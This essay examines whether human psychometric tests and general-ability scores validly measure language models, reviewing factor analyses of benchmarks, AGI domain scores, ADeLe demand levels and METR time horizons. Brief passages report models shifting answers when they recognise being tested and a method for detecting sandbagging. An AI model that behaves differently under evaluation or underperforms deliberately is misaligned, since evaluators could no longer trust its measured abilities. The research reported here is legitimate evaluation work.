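Three models are too few to study differences between models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56, counting each as one respondent, which avoids the main weakness of the GPT-4 demonstration. They used 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking that large human samples had already completed. Their equation adds a response bias to the trait:

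x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the trait, ε is noise, and k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement. A respondent's average answer is θ + b on ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones.

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction, so the correlation between the averages across respondents, ρ, shows which matters more. Bias accounts for a share of (1 + ρ) / 2 of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Over all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

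Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On scales with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the answers barely agreed, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the models appeared less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people.

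Meyer and colleagues ran these tests in spring 2026, with models up to GPT-5.4, and found less bias in the more capable ones. The average size of the bias was 0.48 for models with downloadable weights and 0.23 for proprietary models, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. Only ten of the models were proprietary, but if the trend continues, this bias may shrink. A different problem may grow as models become more capable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* also cites a 2024 finding that models shift their answers towards socially desirable traits, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they recognise that they are being tested, and that more capable models do so more. Meyer and colleagues' method would count such a shift as part of the trait, so a low bias score does not prove that the test is otherwise measuring personality.

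*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites evidence that a model's questionnaire scores can shift substantially when researchers reword the prompt or change the fine-tuning. Based on this and earlier work on the structure of models' answers, the paper concludes that the dimensions distinguishing people from one another may not transfer cleanly to language models.

Other researchers have compared test scores with behaviour, the part of the nomological network that matters most to users. Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with how the models behaved in related tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour. In some cases the two ran in opposite directions, so a company that chose the model with the best test score would have got worse behaviour. Sühr and colleagues cite the mismatch as evidence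 that the tests do not transfer to models.

Models come much closer to the human pattern when they imitate people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 models received 272 people's answers to one psychological scale and predicted the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between the scales, but exaggerated them. This shows that the models have learned how traits go together in people, but not that they have those traits themselves, just as a psychologist can predict an anxious patient's answers without being anxious.

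Even when a model imitates people, the resemblance can be partly due to chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses an index, on which 1 means identical, to compare the factor structure of simulated and real survey responses. On a questionnaire about work performance, the models averaged 0.83, far above the 0.37 expected by chance. On one about engagement at work, they averaged 0.86, but the level expected by chance was 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did not clearly exceed it.

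The format of the questions probably explains some of the failures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes research that inferred models' values from free-form text and largely recovered the structure that psychologists find in human values. It also describes research that found coherent traits by adding choices in detailed scenarios. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether language models lack stable dispositions or need different tests, because an item such as "I like to go to parties" assumes that the respondent has a body.

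### Questions with right answers

None of this settles whether an intelligence test measures the same ability in machines as in people. A model that tends to agree with statements can get an ordinary human personality score, but always choosing the same option on pattern puzzles leads to a low score. Tests whose questions have right answers therefore need separate evidence, and there is much less of it.

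Defenders of human tests can point out that people and models tend to miss the same hard questions, which suggests that the tests measure the same kind of difficulty in both.

García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared how difficult questions were for people and for models, using the exams that Spanish graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy took in January 2026 to enter specialty training. Twelve configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models, differing in reasoning effort or prompt, answered 839 multiple-choice questions. The best configuration got 94.8% right. For 828 of the questions, García-Hidalgo could compare the share of people who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The two shares had a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was the same for people and models.

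The correlation of 0.40 is lower than the models' high scores alone would explain, which suggests that some questions are hard for models for reasons specific to models. High scores could lower the correlation because all 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so four-fifths of the exam contains no information about which questions are harder for them. To test this explanation, García-Hidalgo simulated models that were uniformly better than people on one shared scale of difficulty. These models should also get most questions right, yet the simulated correlation was 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. Questions with images may be among those that are especially hard for models. The odds that a model answered correctly were about a third as high on these as on other questions, even when it received the image.

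The results come from one year's exams, two companies' models and a single run of each configuration, and the 0.63 depends on the simulation's assumptions. García-Hidalgo concludes only that a high score from a model is not equivalent to the same score from a person as evidence of human competence.

Results from school tests are similarly mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to try out new test questions on language models instead of students. Strong models reach the 95th to 99th percentile on American national tests of reading and mathematics, and they distinguish easier items from harder ones to some extent. But they represent the range of human students poorly. Ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of the 1,031 items on a Brazilian national test. When researchers told OpenAI's o1 to answer as various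 students, it still got 99.0% right.

The reply about shared difficulty is therefore partly right, because how hard a question is for people gives some indication of whether a language model will fail it. But invariance requires more than a similar order of difficulty. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display fails on the longest multiplications, which are also the hardest for people, yet this doesn't show that it fails for the same reasons. To establish invariance, researchers would have to estimate loadings and intercepts from both groups and show that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly.

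*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* is closer to such a test. It applies the method for finding biased items to answers from human learners and six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on two tests, one of them a high school chemistry diagnostic. Its purpose is to show teachers which questions are easiest to answer with a chatbot. Six chatbots are a very small sample for estimating anything about machines in general. The method also looks for individual items that stand out, so it cannot show whether the test as a whole measures the same ability in both groups.

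### Prediction without a human trait

A second defence is that a score can be useful if it predicts how well a model will do a piece of work, even if the test doesn't measure a human trait. *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (Simonsen, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language tests. Aeroplanes fly without being birds, and a test of a model's performance can be meaningful even if a test of human linguistic competence gives no evidence about the model's competence.

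Even questionnaires can predict a model's behaviour, but only under some conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Big Five questionnaires with questions about a specific planned action, in 11 models and four behavioural tasks. When a model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted its behaviour about as well as they do in people, but the Big Five questionnaires did not. Across separate conversations, the specific questions predicted only behaviour that did not depend much on the immediate prompt. Giving the model a persona made its answers more stable but did not make its behaviour match them.

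This defence works where somebody has checked the prediction on AI systems, in conditions like those of the intended use. The correlations between IQ and performance at school and work cannot replace that check, because psychologists measured them only in people. The defence is the more useful of the two replies, since most people who consult a score want to know what a system will do.

Once researchers have measured such correlations in models, they have little need for human norms. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a measurement calibrated entirely on machines, which produces no human percentile. The paper applies item response theory, which estimates the properties of the items and the abilities of the test takers together from the answers, to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most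 of the differences between the models: how readily a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score, at 1–3% of the usual cost. The method could also expose simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

Tests designed for AI can also be invalid, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found in a review of 445 benchmarks. Even the way a benchmark adds up correct answers can rest on an unsupported theory of ability. According to Sühr and colleagues, MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple count of correct answers therefore gives law much more weight, although nobody has argued that it is that much better a sign of intelligence. A model that improves by ten percentage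 points in law gains about 176 correct answers, and it would have to fall by 58 percentage points in chemistry to cancel that gain.

Sühr and colleagues still accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models, because the order often stays the same when researchers build a new version of a test. But they say this stability depends on the models having the same training data. People and language models learn from very different material, so a model that beats most people on one task may not beat them on another.

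## Whether one general score can describe an AI system

An IQ score helps predict how a person will do on tasks outside the test because mental abilities are correlated in people. Predicting an AI model's performance in the same way requires evidence that abilities are also correlated across AI models. To look for this evidence, researchers treat each model as a test taker, collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, and apply the factor analysis that psychologists use on people's test scores.

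### What the models' scores have in common

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles and solving mathematics problems. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.56. But one factor was not enough to describe the scores, so the analysis used three, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). These factors explained 33%, 17% and 31% of the differences in scores, and the correlations between them were only 0.22 to 0.51. A model called GPT-NeoX had the highest language modelling score but was below average in both comprehension and reasoning. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as expected with only 29 language models, but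 a method better suited to small samples found nearly the same three groups of tasks.

Larger samples have produced a much stronger general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used 591 models, which remained after near-duplicates were removed from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between its 12 tests was 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The largest sample is in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), which used 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning problems.

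| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of the shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not given | 75% |
| People, typical values | | | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% |

Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. Benchmarks are long, so their scores contain little of the random error that weakens correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also alike. None was spatial, and three of the 12 were collections of knowledge questions that correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with each other, so they were nearly one test counted three times. But the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales are also alike, and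 they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) examined 1,000 models and found that they came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Because many of the models were closely related, the sample contains much less independent evidence than a sample of 1,000 people would.

Below the general factor, the models' abilities do not group the way people's do. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities known from people: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Fitting that structure to the models' scores produced some negative variances, which are impossible. They later arrived at a structure that fitted acceptably, with the general factor and one narrower factor that combined reading with specialist knowledge.

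Newer models seem to have a strong general factor too, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, to 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7. They report that a single factor accounts for 99.8% of what the questions have in common, according to the index

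ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)],

where λ is each question's loading on the factor. With 428 questions, this index is close to 1 almost regardless of the data. If every loading were only 0.3, Σλ would be 128 and the index would still be 0.98. The formula also has no term for a second factor, so it cannot reveal one. The correlations between single subjects and the whole test are more informative. They ranged from 0.81 for mathematics to 0.87 for computer science. A model's total therefore predicts its mathematics score well but leaves about a third of the differences unexplained (1 − 0.81² = 0.34), some of which is noise.

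### Shared ability or model size

If a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 without adjusting for age, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because all three improve as children grow. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children with others of the same age. AI leaderboards make no such adjustment. They include models with a few hundred million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) alongside models hundreds of times larger. Larger models usually have more training compute, and newer ones benefit from better methods. The research group Epoch AI's general index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A factor that separates old, small models from new, large ones may reflect only how much their developers put into them.

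Larger models tend to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the factor and the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29% of the variance in the factor. Scores rose steeply with size up to roughly 10 billion parameters and much more slowly above that. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and at about 0.5 with each of the other two factors.

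Kearns tried to separate size from ability with what he calls the structured capabilities model. The usual factor model is

B = LF + E,

where B holds the models' scores, F their abilities, L the loadings and E the errors. This equation has no place for size, so any effect of size ends up in F. The structured model makes each ability depend on size:

B′ = L[w log n] + E.

Here n is the number of parameters and w is how fast each ability grows with size. The equation also allows for models that are better or worse than expected for their size. B′ is the score B on a stretched scale, log[(B − c) / (1 − B)], where c is the score from guessing. On a question with two options, c is 0.5, so scores of 60% and 90% become −1.4 and 1.4. The scale is stretched because scores tend to rise along an S-shaped curve as models grow, slowly near the guessing level and near 100%.

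The usual model produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance and another with 16%. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns also fitted a version with the stretched scale but no information about size, and its factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The stretched scale therefore split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. These results do not support a claim as strong as Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is an illusion created by size.

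A more direct check is to subtract from every score what size alone predicts and correlate the remainders. This lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size cannot fully explain the original average, because two tasks that had only size in common would correlate at no more than the product of their correlations with size. Size explained at most 52% of the differences in scores on any task, which is a correlation of 0.72. Size alone could therefore produce a correlation of at most about 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 between any two tasks, below the observed average of 0.64.

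An AI model's performance on other tasks also predicts its performance on a given task better than its size does. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18, and predicted how the best-scoring fifth of them would do on the missing one. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured model, 1.47 with an older method that also uses benchmark scores, and 3.56 with size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

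So the general factor reflects more than the number of parameters. It is unclear whether the rest is a shared ability, because two models of the same size can differ in training compute, training data and release date, and the thesis did not adjust for any of these. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", not intelligence, because high scores may reflect what a model has learned rather than how well it handles new problems.

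The cause matters for predictions mainly when someone compares models of similar scale or changes something other than scale, for example by training a model to follow requests (instruction tuning). In the 2023 data from Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). A developer who measured only the gain in reasoning would have been wrong to expect a gain in language modelling too.

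Most buyers choose among a few leading models, which differ much less than the thousands on a leaderboard. A narrower range of ability weakens correlations. If r is the correlation in the full set and u is the spread of the smaller group as a fraction of the full spread, the standard formula gives

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is 0.73, as it was across the 591 models, and the leading models vary a third as much as the rest, r′ is 0.34. A model's lead on one test would then be a fairly weak predictor of its place on another.

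Across the 1,000 models Paquin and Jain studied, ability on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU correlated at 0.965 with ability on the other subjects, which looks like one ability. But when they chose the top 50 models by total score, they missed about 11 of the 50 best models (22%) in science and mathematics.

### The profile of a single model

Factor analysis describes differences between models. It does not show whether any one model is equally good at everything, as an invented example makes clear:

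| Model | Mathematics problems solved | Unfamiliar games solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 75% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 3% |

The two scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the differences. The general score correctly ranks C above B at games, but somebody would have to test the models on games to learn that C fails 97% of them.

This is also why a model's percentile among people on one test can't be inferred from its percentile on another. If people find the games easy, C could be at the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 1st in games, despite being the best model at both. We can make this inference for a person because the correlation and both percentiles come from the same population. A correlation across models only relates a model's rank among models on one test to its rank among models on another.

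Real profiles can be almost this uneven. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on its overall index. The model also had the highest accuracy the tester had recorded on its knowledge test, but did worse than other leading models on hallucination, the tendency to give a false answer instead of admitting ignorance. That spring, the same model scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5.5's leading overall score gave readers no reason to expect a result that low.

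A similar contrast appears across the industry. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no person had proved, yet the top score on Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time, was 92.4%. The systems that proved the theorems may not have taken the exam, so the contrast may partly reflect differences between models as well as uneven ability within a single model.

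Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such gaps with three tests that neuropsychologists use on people: visual pattern puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without notice. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best models matched or exceeded the people on the text versions but did much worse on images. In the token search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with images and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description of the same information.

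In the same search, the people had trouble with something different, remembering which boxes they had opened. Eleven of them averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a list of past moves. The models always had the list, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest image version. Across the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had their lower scores on roughly the same versions as people. The other eight models either showed no such pattern or tended to do relatively well where people struggled.

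The models' combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor was useful here. But for the pattern puzzles in images, the correlation was only 0.09. With ten models, the true value could lie between about −0.6 and 0.7, so it is still unclear whether the general score predicts this ability.

### Scoring ten human abilities

If one number hides uneven abilities, an obvious alternative is to report a score for each ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises a century of factor analyses of human tests and places broad abilities below the general factor. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. The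 definition leaves out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, and derives ten domains from the rest (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026).

Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that can do all the tasks in all ten scores 100%. The tasks include repeating back a list of digits, recalling a story after a delay and keeping a musical beat. The definition comes with no fixed set of questions. Testers choose the best evaluations available and judge the results by hand. The December 2025 version of the paper gives these scores:

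| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

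The individual domain scores are more useful than the total. Between the two models, mathematics and reasoning rose by a combined 13 points, while the two long-term memory domains did not change. A user who needs a system to remember instructions from last month can see this problem in the domain scores, but not in a total of 57%.

Critics have focused on the total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the framework a major improvement over narrow leaderboards but objects to weighting all abilities equally. A system that scores 90% in speed but cannot store memories still gets nine points for its speed, as if speed could make up for the lack of memory. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent.

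*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that in people, an extreme weakness in one faculty usually impairs the whole, and proposes to vary how far strong domains can compensate for weak ones. A standard way of doing this is the generalised mean,

M = [(s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p),

where each s is a domain score between 0 and 1. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5, weak domains count for more and it gets 49%. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is 0% because of the zero for memory storage. The same ten scores can thus support almost any total up to 57%, depending on a choice that no measurement can settle.

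Other choices affect the ten scores themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with taking its domains from a theory that the framework's designers cannot revise to suit a result. But the designers still decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to combine the results and which memory aids to allow. The choice of memory aids could change a score sharply, because many systems make up for poor memory by searching a record of earlier conversations.

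The domains also come from a theory based on differences between people, the same theory that produced the four-ability structure that failed in the 591 models. Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory as a list of what an educated adult can do, and such a list can still be useful if models' abilities are grouped differently. The mismatch would be a problem for anyone who took a high score in one domain as evidence about untested tasks in that domain. The definition is also not meant to predict economic effects, since the paper describes its subject as human-level AI and says the score does not directly predict automation.

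By August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero for memory storage may not hold for the newest models. The lack of later scores soon mattered in a public dispute. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, who had helped write the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then argued from ten requirements he had set in a bet, rather than from the Hendrycks definition.

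### When a general score is enough

A general score supports a prediction about a system's untested ability if researchers have measured that ability in other models and found that it correlates with the score. The system also has to resemble those models in size, training and the form of its input. A text benchmark is weak evidence of how well a system handles images, and a correlation found before instruction tuning may not hold after it.

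Even then, the error varies with the ability being predicted. In Kearns's predictions, the squared error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 for working out sequences of events in time, about 70 times as large. Both tasks belong to the same benchmark, and both predictions used the same method and models. Nobody could have known which prediction to trust without checking them against actual scores.

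How much error is acceptable in a general score depends on how the score is used. A company that wants a shortlist of five models for a new kind of office work can reasonably start with the general score, because a mistake would only mean some extra testing. It should choose between the last two by testing them on the work itself, since leading models are too close together for a general score to separate them reliably.

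An ability has to be measured directly when the question is how good a system is at it in absolute terms or compared with people, when no one has studied the ability across models, or when an error would be dangerous. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can change voters' minds needs a direct test of persuasion, because neither an IQ score nor any of the ten domains measures it.

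## Scales that compare AI with humans without test percentiles

Researchers can compare an AI system with people without ranking it on a human test. They can rate tasks by how few people could do them, or by how long a professional needs to finish them, and see how far up the scale the system gets. They can also give the same task to the system and to a carefully described group of people.

### How few people could do the task

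Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method of describing test questions by what they demand, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). A language model follows written rubrics to label each question on 18 dimensions, from level 0 to level 5 or higher. Eleven dimensions are abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A question about drug doses might demand level 3 in applied science, level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 0 in spatial reasoning.

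These labels show what a benchmark really tests. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), researchers can also predict how a model will do on a new question by relating its successes and failures to the levels.

The rubrics alone don't show how the levels compare with human ability. Level 3 might be ordinary for people on one dimension and exceptional on another. Romero and colleagues therefore want to tie every level to p, the share of the world population that would succeed:

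L = −log_B(p)

With each extra level, the share of people who can do a task falls by a factor of B, the base of the scale. If B is 10, a task that 2% of people could do is at level −log₁₀(0.02) ≈ 1.7, and one that one person in a thousand could do is at level 3. The main advantage is that a new benchmark would not need a new human sample, because a language model can label its questions.

To set the scale, Romero and colleagues collected questions that people had already answered, used only those that need no pictures, and had a language model label them.

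| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 (school assessment) | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 (school assessment) | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
| ICAR (public reasoning test) | Mainly two groups of about 97,000 and 145,000 people, with average ages of 26 and 25 | 25 |
| UK Biobank (health study) | 168,415 British adults, mostly middle-aged | 13 |
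| ReliabilityBench (AI benchmark) | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups resembles humanity as a whole, so language models estimate the success rate for the whole world. Each model receives the question, the sample's success rate and a description of the sample, and allows for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and language. For example, one PISA question asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his steps, and 19% of the students answered it correctly. With a base of 10, a worldwide estimate of 10% would put the question at level 1.0, and an estimate of 5% would put it at level 1.3.

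### Can a language model stand in for humanity?

Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They told five language models how one subgroup had done on a test, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took it. A simple alternative is to assume that everyone did as well as the subgroup. The table compares the errors of the two methods in percentage points.

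| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation with true rates, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 | 6.8 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 | not given | 0.76–0.83 | not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The language models helped on ICAR, where even the worst of them cut the error by more than a third. On TIMSS, three of the five had larger errors than the simple alternative, and all five had lower correlations with the true rates. (The comparison of correlations is rough, because the unadjusted figure is an average over countries and the others pool all the predictions.)

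On TIMSS, the estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but at 0.02 in a group that includes Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to cultural distance, and expect better models and data to narrow the gap. For now the gap is a serious weakness, because most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

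The real extrapolation, from 15-year-old students to everyone alive, including infants and people with dementia, is also much harder than the one they checked. In the check, the subgroup was always part of the group to be predicted, so the model was given part of the answer. The language models' estimates of the gap between students and the world population vary widely. On TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1's world estimates differed from the pupils' actual success rates by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. If 60% of pupils answer a question correctly, lowering that by 9 points puts the question at level 0.3, and lowering it by 44 points puts it at level 0.8.

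Even small errors matter for hard questions. If the true share is 50%, an error of three percentage points moves the level by less than 0.03. If the true share is 4%, the same error could put the question anywhere from level 1.2 to level 2.0. At level 3, where one person in a thousand succeeds, the error is 30 times the true share. Low average errors on ICAR are therefore weak evidence of accuracy at the top of the scale, where the strongest AI systems are.

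### How much harder each level is

Romero and colleagues next calculated a separate base for each dimension. For knowledge, for example, they took the questions on which no other dimension had a higher level than knowledge, averaged the estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and fitted a straight line through the averages. The base is B = 10^m, where m is the slope of the line. A slope of 1 would mean that each step up the rubric does make success ten times rarer.

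The bases were 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5.1 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Between levels 1 and 5, the share of people who succeed therefore falls by a factor of about 670 for knowledge (5.1⁴) but only about 7 for comprehension (1.6⁴). A system at level 5 on both would have knowledge that is far rarer among people than its comprehension.

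Romero and colleagues report that, on the adjusted scales, current AI systems score higher on knowledge than on the other dimensions, relative to people. That is plausible, since a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read. But the paper gives no table of the models' levels, and the adjustment relies on the same uncertain world estimates. Language models produced both the estimates and the rubric levels, so the two may agree partly for that reason.

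The dimension closest to persuasion is mind modelling and social cognition, which covers reasoning about other people's beliefs, wishes and emotions. Its slope was negative, which would imply that questions demanding more of this ability were easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute the negative slope to a shortage of questions at the higher levels and give no base for this dimension.

### How long the task takes a person

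METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon can work for much less than two hours on such tasks, because AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

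To measure length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

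log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how much that chance falls each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For 80% reliability, the left side is log 4 = 1.39, and the same model's horizon is 26 minutes.

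A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March 2026. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

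METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and gives a doubling time of four months.

### What an hour on the scale is worth

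An hour is much easier to understand than a point on an abstract index, but equal multiples of time don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Among tasks longer than those METR has tested, there could be more ranges where difficulty barely rises with length, or ranges where it rises unusually fast.

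Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to record progress in software ability well, even where its minutes should not be taken literally.

The minutes also depend on the people METR timed. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

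METR's average time leaves out people who failed, most of whom would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. But METR also believes that its times exceed what an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the people it hires have never seen the project before. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

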